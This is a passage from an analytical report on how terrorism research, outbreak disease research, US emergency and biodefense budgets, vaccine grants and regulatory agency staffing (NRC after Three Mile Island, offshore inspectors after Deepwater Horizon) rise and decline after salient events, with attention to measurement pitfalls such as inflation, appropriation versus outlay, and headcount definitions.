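The pandemic also shows why a surge in papers on one hazard can overstate the growth in research as a whole. Riccaboni and Verginer (2021), in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research*, compared life-science topics more and less closely related to COVID-19, before and after the pandemic began, and concluded that the shift towards COVID-19 had displaced unrelated research. If a laboratory stops studying tuberculosis to work on COVID-19, the excess effort on COVID-19 is real, but part of it has been moved from another hazard.

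### Terrorism research after 2001

Research on terrorism does not seem to have faded the way research on SARS did. For *How did 9/11 affect terrorism research?*, Phillips (2023) collected more than 6,000 articles from 1970 to 2019 with "terrorism" or "terrorist" in the title. The yearly number rose to record levels after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and had not fallen by 2019.

This finding concerns the number of articles, not their share. Figures from Klingelhöfer and colleagues imply that the science index of Web of Science grew by about 70 percent between 2004 and 2016. If research in general grew at that rate, a field with a constant number of articles would have lost about two fifths of its share. Counts of terrorism research also differ, and at least one that ends in 2011 peaks in 2002 and declines steadily from the mid-2000s.

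The worldwide total also hides a decline in the United States, the country that the terrorists attacked. In *Who Are the Terrorism Researchers?* (2025), Phillips reports that the number of terrorism scholars based there fell substantially during the 2010s, as attention to the subject declined in the country. Scholars in the United States, Britain and Israel averaged about 79 percent of the field until 2010, but only 49 percent in 2018 and 2019. Over the same period, scholars in China and Pakistan went from almost none to about 7 percent.

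Phillips suggests several likely reasons for this shift: poorer countries were producing more research in general, a new school of "critical terrorism studies" encouraged perspectives from outside the West, and terrorism itself had increased in Pakistan. So the continuing high number of articles is only partly a lasting response to the 2001 attacks. Some articles were written in response to later attacks elsewhere, and some would probably have been written anyway as research grew in countries like China.

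Counting only specialist journals would misdate the surge. Schuurman (2018), in *Research on Terrorism, 2007–2016*, found 143 items in such journals in 2007 and an average of 367 a year from 2008 to 2016. The increase came mainly from seven journals that opened between 2007 and 2014. An analyst with only this series might conclude that researchers took seven years to respond to the attacks. The count would also miss most of the field, since Phillips found that fewer than 1,000 of the articles he counted were in journals with "terrorism" or "terrorist" in their names.

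Estimates of the field's size also vary widely. Phillips's search returned 6,880 articles, but *Fifty years of scholarly research on terrorism* (Haghani, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2022) puts the literature at more than 18,000 items. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) located over 20,000 studies more than a decade before Phillips's data end.

Of those 20,000 studies, Lum and colleagues found only seven with moderately rigorous evaluations of counter-terrorism programmes. Much of the rest may have been useful in other ways, such as by helping doctors treat survivors. But a paper about a hazard is not necessarily an attempt to reduce it, so a count of papers overstates the effort to reduce it. Similarly, 5.5 percent of publications on the diseases that Sweileh studied concerned vaccines.

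One explanation for the contrast with SARS is that terrorist attacks continued while SARS disappeared. Similarly, Kagan and colleagues found that research was fairly steady on diseases that infect people every year, such as HIV/AIDS, hepatitis B and C, and influenza in general, but rose with outbreaks of SARS, swine flu and Ebola and fell once they were over.

However, research does not always follow the course of the hazard or official priorities. Reported US cases of Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that ticks spread, rose from 8,257 in 1993 to 22,014 in 2012, but according to Morgan and David, the disease's share of papers had stopped growing after about a decade of rapid increase. Avian influenza attracted a steady 350 to 400 papers a year from 2004 to 2009 despite few human cases, because scientists feared that it would cause a pandemic. WHO included SARS and MERS among its priority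 diseases in 2017 and 2018, but Kagan and colleagues report that research on them did not grow relative to research on other diseases.

### Who writes the additional papers

Many people who write papers during a surge are new to the subject. Kagan and colleagues measured an author's experience as the time since the author's first publication. They also calculated how many papers authors wrote on each disease, leaving out authors who wrote only one.

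| Disease | Median experience (years) | Mean papers per repeat author |
|---|---|---|
| SARS | 4 | 3.84 |
| Swine flu | 5 | 3.45 |
| Ebola | 5 | 4.07 |
| Avian influenza | 5 | 4.47 |
| Hepatitis B | 5 | 4.42 |
| Influenza | 6 | 5.04 |
| MERS | 7 | 3.86 |
| HIV/AIDS | 7 | 6.31 |
| Hepatitis C | 8 | 5.24 |

SARS researchers had the least experience. Authors who wrote repeatedly about swine flu or SARS wrote fewer papers on them than authors did on HIV or hepatitis C. Low figures for MERS and Ebola are less informative because research on them had surged recently, so authors had had less time to publish again. MERS researchers were unusually experienced for people studying an outbreak disease, perhaps because many had already worked on SARS, although Kagan and colleagues did not test this.

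Terrorism research depends even more visibly on people who soon leave. Phillips found that only 1,723 of 9,986 authors, or 17 percent, had written two or more articles. Schuurman found that even in specialist journals, 75 percent of authors contributed only once in ten years. He worries that such authors are unlikely to know the field's debates in depth.

Newcomers can also change which disciplines study a hazard. Silke (2004), in *Terrorism, 9/11 and psychology*, estimated that probably fewer than 20 psychologists were actively researching terrorism in the two decades before the 2001 attacks. After the attacks, psychologists became the largest group in the field and outnumbered political scientists for about ten years, according to Phillips. Research on the medical aspects of terrorism also increased sharply.

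With this turnover, a steady number of papers does not mean that the same people kept working on the problem. If most authors write one paper and leave, output can fall quickly when new authors stop arriving. Terrorism research stayed large because new authors kept arriving. A funder who wants lasting expertise should therefore count repeat authors as well as papers.

Changing fields also puts scientists at a disadvantage, which researchers call the *pivot penalty*. Established scientists who move to a new subject are thought to lose some of the benefit of their expertise, professional contacts and reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty even among applicants to PhD programmes, who have had little time to acquire any of these. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage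 in admissions. But students who switched and enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptionally influential work.

PhD admissions differ greatly from emergency research, where journals and funders may be eager for newcomers. If the penalty applies there too, a hundred papers by people who have just switched fields would contain less useful work than a hundred by specialists, even though they count the same. The surge in papers would then overstate the growth in effective research, by an amount that can't be determined from the count alone.

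The SARS surge produced some very influential work. Of the ten most cited coronavirus articles that Klingelhöfer and colleagues found, eight came out in 2003. The 290 articles from that year received 30,397 citations, or about 105 each, but those eight received about 35 percent of the total. They include the first descriptions of a new virus, which later researchers would cite whether or not the authors had previously worked on coronaviruses, so their citations are weak evidence against a pivot penalty.

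Most papers have far less influence. *The Golden Age*, which discusses research on terrorism, reports that half of the roughly 38 million scientific papers from 1900 to 2005 were never cited. Weighting papers by citations would give less importance to work that nobody used. But citations take years to accumulate, so an analyst can use this method for SARS today but not for a surge that began last year.

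## Following research and preparedness budgets

Researchers need money before they can produce papers, so public budgets should respond to a salience event sooner than publications do. How much sooner depends on which stage of spending one counts, since years can pass between a budget request and the resulting payments.

### From request to payment

In the United States, extra money after an emergency usually begins with a request from the president. Congress then passes an *appropriation*, a law that lets an agency commit a certain amount to a purpose. When the agency signs a contract or awards a grant, it incurs an *obligation*, a legally binding commitment to pay. An *outlay* is the payment itself. The Congressional Budget Office, which defines these terms in a public guide, notes that agencies often have only one or a few years to obligate money before it expires. The federal fiscal year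 runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends.

The 2016 Zika response shows how far apart these stages can be. Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe brain defects in babies whose mothers catch it during pregnancy. WHO declared an international emergency on February 1, 2016. The table combines dates from the Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding* (2016) with amounts from KFF's *The Status of Funding for Zika* (2016) and the Government Accountability Office's *Zika Supplemental Funding* (2018).

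| Stage | Date | Amount | Time since WHO's declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's request | February 22, 2016 | $1,885m | 3 weeks |
| Officials identify existing money to redirect | April 6, 2016 | $589m | 2 months |
| Appropriation becomes law | September 29, 2016 | $1,108m | 8 months |
| Health department has obligated nearly all of its $932m | September 30, 2017 | $932m | 20 months |
| Health department has paid out 21 percent | December 31, 2017 | $196m | 23 months |

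The funding request came three weeks after WHO declared the Zika emergency, and the appropriation came eight months after the declaration. Most of the payments came more than two years after it. WHO ended the emergency in November 2016, and thirteen months later the health department still had about four fifths of its money left to pay out.

The year of the peak also depends on whether the series tracks appropriations, obligations or payments. President Obama signed the law on the second-to-last day of fiscal 2016, so all the money appears in that year in a series of appropriations. The health department obligated nearly all of its share in fiscal 2017 and made most of its payments in fiscal 2018 or later.

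Appropriations best show when a government decided to act, and obligations best show when recipients could start work. Outlays are closer to when the work took place, but they can come after it. Los Angeles County, for instance, paid its mosquito-control organisation from its own funds and then claimed the money back from the federal government. County officials told the Government Accountability Office that at least three months usually passed between receiving an invoice and drawing the federal money.

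Both chambers of Congress had passed Zika bills by May 19, so about 60 percent of the wait between the request and the law came after that date. The chambers disagreed about where the money should come from and who could receive it. The House bill would have taken all of its $622 million from existing funds, while nearly all of the Senate's $1.1 billion was new. A compromise then failed three times in the Senate, partly because opponents thought it would keep money from some family-planning clinics.

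Congress had acted much faster on Ebola. According to KFF, the president requested emergency money on November 5, 2014, and Congress approved more than $5 billion. The law took effect on December 16, six weeks after the request, compared with seven months for Zika. But the Ebola request came about three months after WHO's declaration, so the total lag from declaration to law was roughly four months for Ebola and eight for Zika. Measuring only the time in Congress would make the difference look much larger.

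While Congress debated, officials redirected existing money to work on Zika. Of the $589 million they identified in April, $510 million came from Ebola funds. A spending series for Zika should include the redirected money, but a series for all outbreaks should not count the $510 million as new, because it was already included as Ebola funding. Adding the redirected money to the later appropriation would also count some dollars twice, since Congress set aside $44 million to repay a preparedness programme that officials had borrowed from.

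Redirected money can reach recipients sooner. The United States had $390 million for Zika work overseas, including $215 million originally meant for Ebola. By September 2018, agencies had paid out 68 percent of the total, including a larger share of the redirected money than of the new appropriation, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Emergency Assistance for Zika* (2019). Work was still slow to start in some places. The US aid agency had no health programme of its own in 22 of the 26 countries where it supported Zika work, and in some of them it first had to build relationships with local officials.

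Existing arrangements with recipients also shorten the lag in domestic funding. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mostly used agreements it already had with health departments, which helped it obligate money soon after Congress acted. In October 2017, it began approving health departments in advance to receive emergency funds, so future funds could reach them faster even if Congress took just as long to act.

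### Emergency and regular money

The Zika law was a *supplemental appropriation*, which adds money to budgets that Congress has already passed. Congress often designates such money as emergency spending, which effectively exempts it from any annual spending limits in force (Congressional Research Service, *The Fiscal Responsibility Act (FRA) in FY2025*, 2024). Legislators can then respond to an outbreak without cutting another programme.

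Regular funding usually takes longer. The president normally sends Congress a budget in about February for the fiscal year that starts in October. An event in March 2025 would have come just too late for the fiscal 2026 request, so the first regular request that could reflect it would have been for fiscal 2027, which began 19 months after the event. Congress can add money to a pending bill, but it often passes its regular bills late. It enacted the health budget for fiscal 2026 on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). During such delays, temporary funding laws typically keep programmes at the previous year's level, which can hide a decision to spend more.

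Emergency money tends to produce the peak of a surge, while regular money determines how much lasts, so the two are worth measuring separately as well as together. A series that counts only regular funding can miss a surge almost entirely. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) leaves out supplemental funds to keep its years comparable. That makes sense for planning a permanent programme, but an analyst who applied the same rule to 2020 would leave out the money from the four supplemental laws Congress passed that year in response to COVID-19.

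### Adjusting for inflation

Budgets usually give amounts in each year's dollars. Comparing years requires multiplying each amount, including the baseline, by the price level in a chosen base year and dividing by the price level in the year of the spending.

Even modest inflation can change the year in which spending peaks. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007), the US health department spent $4,035 million on defence against biological weapons in fiscal 2003 and $4,148 million in fiscal 2005, its highest figure up to 2006. But consumer prices rose by about 6 percent between those years, so the 2005 figure is worth about $3,910 million in 2003 dollars, and the inflation-adjusted peak falls in fiscal 2003.

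Energy research budgets from the 1970s need a much larger adjustment for inflation. In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States, and the world oil price roughly quadrupled within months. US consumer prices rose by about 86 percent from 1973 to 1980, so a research budget had to nearly double to keep its purchasing power. After adjusting for inflation, federal funding for energy research more than doubled from 1973 to its peak around the end of the decade, then fell by more than half during the 1980s.

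This surge took about six years to peak, longer than the response to most outbreaks. The lag is harder to attribute to the first oil shock because a second followed the Iranian revolution of 1979. The decline also began before the hazard had clearly eased. The Reagan administration, which preferred to let companies develop commercial energy technology, was cutting research budgets by fiscal 1982, four years before the oil price collapsed.

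### US biodefense after 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed produced a large and unusually lasting rise in spending on *biodefense*, or protection against biological weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compiled yearly figures from the budgets of 11 federal departments and agencies. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the figures for 2007 are estimates.

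| Fiscal year | All biodefense | Without BioShield and postal money | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,327 | 1,152 | 583 |
| 2002 | 4,970 | 4,383 | 1,179 |
| 2003 | 5,604 | 5,604 | 2,616 |
| 2004 | 7,206 | 6,321 | 3,063 |
| 2005 | 9,509 | 6,537 | 3,107 |
| 2006 | 6,722 | 6,722 | 3,170 |
| 2007 | 6,222 | 6,222 | 3,024 |

The third column leaves out two irregular items, Project BioShield and funding for the US Postal Service. Congress funded Project BioShield, a programme for buying drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, in a few large sums. The Postal Service received money in three of the years. Some of that money is recorded under fiscal 2001, although the anthrax letters came to light only after that year ended, so it was probably part of the response and does not belong in the baseline.

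Total funding peaked in fiscal 2005 at 7.2 times its 2001 level, and 66 percent of the increase remained a year later. Without the irregular items, funding peaked in fiscal 2006 at 5.8 times its 2001 level, and 91 percent of the increase remained a year later. The series without irregular items better describes continuing programmes, while the full series is closer to the total that Congress provided.

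Research funding grew more slowly than the rest of biodefense funding. In fiscal 2002, overall biodefense funding without the irregular items had reached 58 percent of its peak excess, while research had reached 23 percent. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, spent $53 million on biodefense research programmes in 2001, $198 million in 2002 and $1,821 million in 2004. Government funding for research facilities, which paid for new laboratories, rose from $122 million in 2002 to $916 million in 2003, then fell to $108 million in 2004, though the laboratories remained.

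BioShield funding is hard to assign to a year because Congress provided the money long before agencies spent it. Congress set aside $5.6 billion, recorded in the budget as $885 million in fiscal 2004, $2,507 million in 2005 and $2,175 million in 2009. Agencies could use the first two sums until 2008 and the third until 2013. The Center originally counted BioShield money in the year agencies obligated it, or legally committed to spend it. It switched to the year of appropriation after the government cancelled a major contract, which showed that obligated money is not always spent.

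For later years, *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) uses two definitions of civilian biodefense. The broad one covers every programme with significant biodefense goals, even if it also serves other purposes. The strict one covers only programmes that deal entirely with deliberate biological threats to civilians. Amounts are again in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Broad total | Strict total |
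|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 5,840 | 671 |
| 2007 | 5,486 | 646 |
| 2008 | 5,455 | 615 |
| 2009 | 8,176 | 2,783 |
| 2009 without BioShield | 6,001 | 608 |
| 2010 | 5,654 | 435 |
| 2011 | 5,734 | 558 |
| 2012 | 5,560 | 478 |

The 2009 spike is the last BioShield sum, not a second surge. From 2006 to 2012, the broad total fell by 5 percent and the strict total by 29 percent. Consumer prices rose by about 14 percent over the same period, so the real declines were about 16 and 37 percent. Spreading the BioShield money evenly over the years in which agencies could use it removes the spike, and the strict total then falls by 32 percent instead of 29, before adjusting for inflation.

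Most biodefense money went to programmes with several purposes, which received 91 percent of the broad total in 2012. One of them helps hospitals handle a sudden influx of patients, which is as useful after an earthquake as after an attack. Another funds basic research on how microbes cause disease. Narrow programmes include research on anthrax vaccines and BioWatch, which monitors the air for dangerous microbes.

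Programmes with several purposes may last longer because more people have a reason to defend them, or they may only look more durable because their biodefense part can shrink while the total budget stays the same. Sell and Watson counted the whole of each programme, even when biodefense was a secondary goal. They also warn that agencies had merged some biodefense programmes into larger budget lines, which made funding appear higher. Because of this relabelling, the broad total probably overstates how much biodefense work survived. The strict total understates it by leaving out most of the laboratories and hospitals that would respond to an attack.

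Still, the broad surge lasted much longer than the surge in Ebola research. Sell and Watson do not give a separate figure for 2001, but the Center's data imply a civilian baseline of $0.4 billion if all Defense Department money is excluded and $1.2 billion if all of it is included. With either baseline, about 80 percent of the 2006 spending above it remained in 2012 after adjusting for inflation. If that excess had declined at a constant percentage rate, its half-life would be nearly 19 years.

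Joining the two series would be a mistake. The Center reports $6.7 billion for fiscal 2006, while Sell and Watson report $5.8 billion, largely because Sell and Watson leave out programmes that protect only soldiers. Using the Center's figures up to 2005 and Sell and Watson's from 2006 would show a one-year drop of 17 percent, excluding BioShield. The drop in the Center's own series is less than 5 percent.

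Definitions later became even broader. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated "health security" funding at $12.9 billion in fiscal 2017, more than twice the biodefense total of a few years earlier. This figure includes nuclear, radiological and chemical threats and major disasters. Only about 13 percent, or $1.7 billion, was for biosecurity programmes against bioterrorism. Watson and Watson also report that the government kept no official total, which is why the long series come from outside researchers.

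The US health department received $6.7 billion in fiscal 2025 for medical countermeasures such as drugs, vaccines and tests, according to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response. That is almost exactly the broad biodefense budget proposed for fiscal 2014, but the 2025 figure covers pandemic influenza and drug-resistant infections and leaves out other departments, so the two amounts can't be used to tell whether biodefense funding recovered, stayed level or fell.

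### Grants to states and hospitals

Following a single programme avoids some of these problems. Since the 2001 attacks, the federal government has given health departments yearly grants to prepare for emergencies. CDC's budget for state and local preparedness, which includes these grants, was about $940 million in fiscal 2002, judging by Sell and Watson's statement that the $658 million proposed for 2014 was 30 percent lower. Funding for the grants was $735 million in both fiscal 2025 and 2026, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026), a Trust for America's Health advocacy document that asks Congress for $1 billion.

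The grants were still at about 78 percent of their 2002 level in dollars 24 years later. But consumer prices rose by roughly 80 percent over that time, so although the programme survived, its grants lost more than half of their purchasing power.

Preparedness grants can also appear to grow suddenly when awards in one year are compared with appropriations in the next. The Government Accountability Office's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) reports $654 million for fiscal 2024, which counts awards to states and other recipients. The fiscal 2025 figure of $735 million is the appropriation. The two measures differed by a similar amount in fiscal 2013, when health departments received $584 million, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *HHS funds strengthen national health security*, out of a CDC budget of about $666 million for state and local preparedness. The apparent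 12 percent rise between 2024 and 2025 is therefore probably not real.

Hospital grants fell further, from a peak of $498 million in 2003 to about $227 million in 2018, with a brief recovery from $362 million in 2009 to $391 million in 2010, according to *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020). Assuming a baseline of zero, the half-life from 2003 to 2018 was about 13 years in nominal dollars, or 9.5 years after adjusting for inflation.

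COVID-19 did not restore this funding. By fiscal 2024, the hospital grants had reached $240 million, 6 percent more than in 2018, while consumer prices had risen by about 25 percent. Hospitals also received large amounts of emergency aid during the pandemic, so the grants are a poor measure of the total response. They do suggest that even a very large salience event need not raise, in real terms, the regular budget of a programme created after an earlier one.

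### Vaccine grants after COVID-19 and mpox

Coronavirus vaccine research had a much shorter surge. *Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development* (Fleming, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports over $6.7 billion in grants from governments and foundations between 2020 and 2025. Grants that started in 2020 accounted for 51 percent of the money. The share fell to 7.4 percent (roughly $500 million) in 2023 and about 1.7 percent (roughly $110 million) in 2024. In 2025, funders awarded $35 million, about 1 percent of the 2020 amount.

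The United States cut back especially sharply. It awarded nearly $2.5 billion from 2020 to 2023, but $51 million in 2024 and $6 million in 2025.

The earliest grants were nearly all for vaccines against the virus then in circulation. As new variants spread, funders became more interested in vaccines that would protect against future variants or several coronaviruses at once. Grants for these broader vaccines peaked at $199 million in 2022, two years after grants for coronavirus vaccines as a whole, then fell to $99 million in 2023, $35 million in 2024 and $26 million in 2025. Anyone looking only at the total would miss this later surge.

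These figures record awards rather than spending, because Fleming and colleagues assigned each grant's full value to the year it started. As with the five-year grant described earlier, this makes funding look higher at its peak and shorter-lived. When grants overlap, it can also move the peak by several years. Suppose a funder makes four-year grants and pays each in equal yearly instalments, starting in the year of the award. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

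| Year | New awards | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 40 | 160 |
| 4 | 40 | 170 |
| 5 | 40 | 80 |

New awards peak at $400 million in year 1 and fall by 90 percent within two years. Payments peak at $170 million in year 4, when new awards have already been low for two years, and fall only when the large early grants end. New awards are therefore useful for predicting a decline but a poor measure of how much research is going on.

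The same calculation gives a rough estimate of this effect for coronavirus vaccines. If funders had paid every grant in equal parts over three years, payments would have peaked at about $2.0 billion in 2022, whereas awards peaked at $3.4 billion in 2020. Payments in 2025 would have been about $215 million, six times the value of new awards. That is 11 percent of peak payments, while new awards in 2025 were 1 percent of their peak. The true difference was probably smaller, because funders paid for much of the early vaccine work quickly. The US government also cancelled some existing grants in 2025, and a series of awards does not include such cuts.

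The decline is steep by either method, but the grants leave out companies' own research spending, so they don't measure how much coronavirus vaccine research fell overall. Fleming and colleagues describe a return to near pre-pandemic levels, but their series starts in 2020, so it has no pre-pandemic baseline to check this against. They also mention reasons other than neglect for the fall in funding for broader vaccines. Existing vaccines still prevented severe disease, and manufacturers had shown that they could update them quickly.

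Vaccine grants for mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, followed a similar course after the disease spread worldwide in 2022. They peaked at about $169 million in 2023, then fell to $79 million in 2024 and $32 million in 2025. With a baseline of zero, two-year retention was 19 percent and the half-life was about 10 months. The fall continued even though WHO declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024. These data have the same accounting problem, so laboratories may well have received more money in 2025 than the new awards indicate.

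### Donor aid for preparedness

International aid is harder to follow because the Brookings estimates of donor spending on work that benefits many countries cover only 2013, 2015 and 2017. With 2013 as the baseline, the peak ratio is 1.2 and two-year retention is 79 percent.

The researchers' summary does not give separate yearly figures for preparedness, which could have kept much less of its increase than the category as a whole. For example, preparedness might have accounted for the entire $1.4 billion increase up to 2015, and spending on everything else in the category might have grown by $0.5 billion over the next two years. Since the total fell by $0.3 billion, preparedness spending would then have fallen by $0.8 billion, leaving 43 percent of the surge.

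One of the researchers estimated that the world needed an additional $3.4 billion a year for pandemic preparedness. Even at its peak, the rise in funding after Ebola would have covered only about two fifths of that.

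## Counting agency staff

In the 14 months after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of April 2010, the US Department of the Interior hired 30 people to inspect offshore drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. It gained only 15 inspectors overall because others left, according to the Government Accountability Office audit *Oil and Gas Management* (2012). A budget series would include the money for these jobs, but it would not show that half the hires replaced inspectors who had left.

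### What to count

Authorized posts are the jobs an agency has permission to fill, and filled posts are those with someone in them on a given date. Full-time equivalents (FTEs) measure working time, so two people who work half-time make one FTE, and a full-time employee who starts halfway through the year counts as half an FTE for that year.

An agency can have fewer staff than it is authorized to have. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, had a budget for 2,921 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in fiscal 2025 but used 2,809, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*.

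Year-end headcounts differ most from FTEs when an agency is growing. The NRC planned to have 3,240 permanent full-time staff at the end of fiscal 1980 but an average of 3,017 over the year (*Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1981*, 1980). The average better measures that year's work, though the year-end number is more useful for judging what the agency could do next.

Neither number includes contractors. In fiscal 1979, the NRC's research office had 154 employees and committed $157 million. Only $6 million of that went to staff pay and benefits, and most of the rest paid for work by outside laboratories and companies. A cut in this outside work could therefore leave the staff count almost unchanged.

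In 1979, about a quarter of NRC's staff worked in inspection and enforcement, so total staff is a poor measure of inspection. Employees' skills also matter, but they are harder to count than jobs. GAO's *Strategic Human Capital Management* (2017) found that NRC had no systematic way of tracking what its employees could do. By May 2020, NRC had introduced skills assessments for most of its core positions.

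Agencies sometimes change how they count staff. In fiscal 1982, the White House budget office began controlling NRC's staff by FTEs instead of year-end posts, according to NRC's internal budget review *FY 1983*. For the years just before the change, average employment is closer to FTEs than the year-end headcount is.

### Why staff arrive after money

An agency usually can't expand until its next budget. At a meeting in the late 1970s, NRC officials were looking for staff to work on urgent problems. One pointed out that they had settled the agency's budget and staff ceiling almost a year earlier, so they had to consider which other work they could delay.

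Once an agency has permission to hire, it has to advertise the job, draw up a list of qualified candidates, interview them and check their backgrounds. The federal target for these steps is 80 days. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2014) found that hiring took an average of 182 days for offshore inspectors who started work between October 2012 and March 2013, and 197 days for petroleum engineers. Officials said candidates had often found other work by the time the government contacted them.

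New employees then need training. Experienced staff have to provide much of it, which leaves them less time for their own inspections. An agency may therefore do less oversight at first, even as its headcount rises.

There may also be few qualified people to hire. Testa (2009) reports in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Aggressively Expands Headcount* that the American nuclear industry did little hiring after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and that most university programmes in nuclear engineering disappeared. When interest in nuclear power revived around 2000, there were almost no younger engineers to recruit.

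### Nuclear regulation after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC first moved staff from other work to deal with the accident. Congress then funded more staff, including inspectors based permanently at power plants.

The table combines NRC's budget documents with GAO's audit and NRC's *Project Aim 2020*, which reviews 40 years of the agency's budgets and staffing.

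| Fiscal year | Staff | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 2,751 | Average employment |
| 1980 | 3,017 | Planned average employment |
| 1981 | 3,313 | Planned average employment |
| 1982 | 3,396 | Planned FTEs |
| 2005 | 3,061 | Budgeted FTEs |
| 2011 | 3,931 | Budgeted FTEs |
| 2017 | about 3,340 | Budgeted FTEs |
| 2025 | 2,809 | Actual FTEs |
| 2026 | 2,802 | Budgeted FTEs |
| 2027 | 2,606 | Requested FTEs |

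Staff numbers clearly began to rise in fiscal 1980, so the onset lag was between 6 and 18 months. Most of the planned growth was over by fiscal 1982, about three years after the accident, and officials recommended only 26 more FTEs by 1984. The peak ratio was about 1.2, far below the 5.8 for continuing biodefense programmes, partly because the NRC was already large before the accident.

These figures are approximate. The 1979 baseline includes six months after the accident, which may make the surge look slightly smaller, and the figures for 1980 to 1982 are plans. The NRC expected to have 3,390 people at the end of fiscal 1981 but later reduced this estimate to 3,300.

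The budget figures make the same surge look larger. NRC's request for fiscal 1981 was 43 percent higher than its 1979 budget, but consumer prices had risen by about 25 percent, so the real increase was about 15 percent. Planned average staff rose by 20 percent. Staff counts need no adjustment for inflation, which is a considerable advantage when prices are rising this fast.

Much of the increase lasted a long time. In 15 of the 25 years before fiscal 2005, NRC had more staff than its 40-year average of 3,207 FTEs, which means it kept at least 71 percent of the planned increase over the 1979 baseline in those years. It kept 48 percent in 2005 and 9 percent in 2025, and its 2027 request is 5 percent below the 1979 level.

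The growing number of reactors, along with the accident, helps explain why NRC staffing remained high. The United States had about 70 operating reactors in 1979, 78 in 1982 and 104 in 2005. NRC's staff per operating reactor rose from about 40 in 1979 to 44 in 1982, then fell to 29 in 2005. The comparison is rough because many of the staff in 1979 were reviewing reactors that were not yet built, some of which never opened. Still, the accident probably explains the initial jump in staffing better than workload does.

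NRC added 870 FTEs between 2005 and 2011, more than the increase of 645 planned after Three Mile Island, even though this later expansion did not follow a nuclear accident. The agency had expected 20 applications to build 29 reactors in all, but some of the new staff worked on security, licence renewals and other tasks. The expected construction boom did not happen, and by 2017 NRC had 587 fewer FTEs than in 2011.

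Nearly all of the hiring in this expansion came before the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan in March 2011, so the disaster explains little of the 2011 peak. World Nuclear News' *US NRC could shrink by 10% in five years, says report* (2015) puts the peak even earlier, in fiscal 2010, at 3,976 employees.

The official record also contains a mistake about this peak. The transcript of a 2016 NRC briefing gives the number of employees in 2010 as 4,800 and describes the 3,348 expected at the start of fiscal 2017 as a 17 percent reduction. A fall from 4,800 to 3,348 would be 30 percent. A 17 percent reduction implies a peak of about 4,030, which is close to the other counts.

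NRC staffing fell quickly again in 2025, after two years of growth. The agency lost 335 employees in fiscal 2025 and hired 105. Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that a commissioner told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months, including many senior executives and experts, and added 59.

Fading memories of Three Mile Island are unlikely to explain such a sudden drop. Workload can't explain it either, because it was increasing. The reductions were partly government policy. *Nuclear regulators signal shift to vigorous licensing* (Camacho, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the NRC's chair described plans to let the workforce shrink as people left while moving resources towards licensing new reactors. The NRC also mentions a scheme that encouraged federal employees to resign, and higher pay in private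 industry.

### Offshore inspection after Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), the government had 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities in the Gulf. Two months before the explosion, the Interior Department had asked for money for six more.

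The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over inspections in October 2011, gives a lower starting number, 55, in its *Reforms*. The table starts from this number and adds the net gains that GAO reported.

| Date | Gulf inspectors | Gain since the spill |
|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | 55 | 0 |
| June 2011 | about 70 | 15 |
| March 2012 | about 74 | 19 |
| Early 2015 | 92 | 37 |
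| 2016 | 92 | 37 |

The early 2015 figure comes from BSEE's *Reforms since the Deepwater Horizon Tragedy*, an undated summary that the bureau wrote shortly before it proposed new well control rules that April. The bureau may have reached 92 inspectors earlier.

The onset lag was therefore at most 14 months, and the peak lag was between two and five years. The peak ratio was 1.7, or 1.5 if there were 60 inspectors at the start. All of the increase remained in 2016, but that is too soon after the peak to show whether it lasted.

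Hiring figures alone would greatly exaggerate the growth. By March 2012, almost two years after the spill, the government had hired 43 new inspectors and lost 24. The net gain of 19 was only about half of the eventual increase. Officials told GAO that many senior staff had left and that new safety rules required inspectors to spend more days offshore without a matching pay increase.

Spending again rose faster than staff. According to BSEE's *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2013*, spending on offshore safety and enforcement rose 37 percent, from an estimated $134 million in fiscal 2011 to $182 million in 2012. Full-time-equivalent staff rose 10 percent, from 638 to 703. The bureau requested another 63 full-time equivalents for 2013.

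The same document shows that between 2011 and 2012 BSEE moved staff whom it pays for with fees and rents into a separate category. That category grew from 19 to 191, while the number of staff that the bureau pays for directly fell from 619 to 512. Counting only the directly paid staff would therefore show a 17 percent cut in a year when the bureau was expanding.

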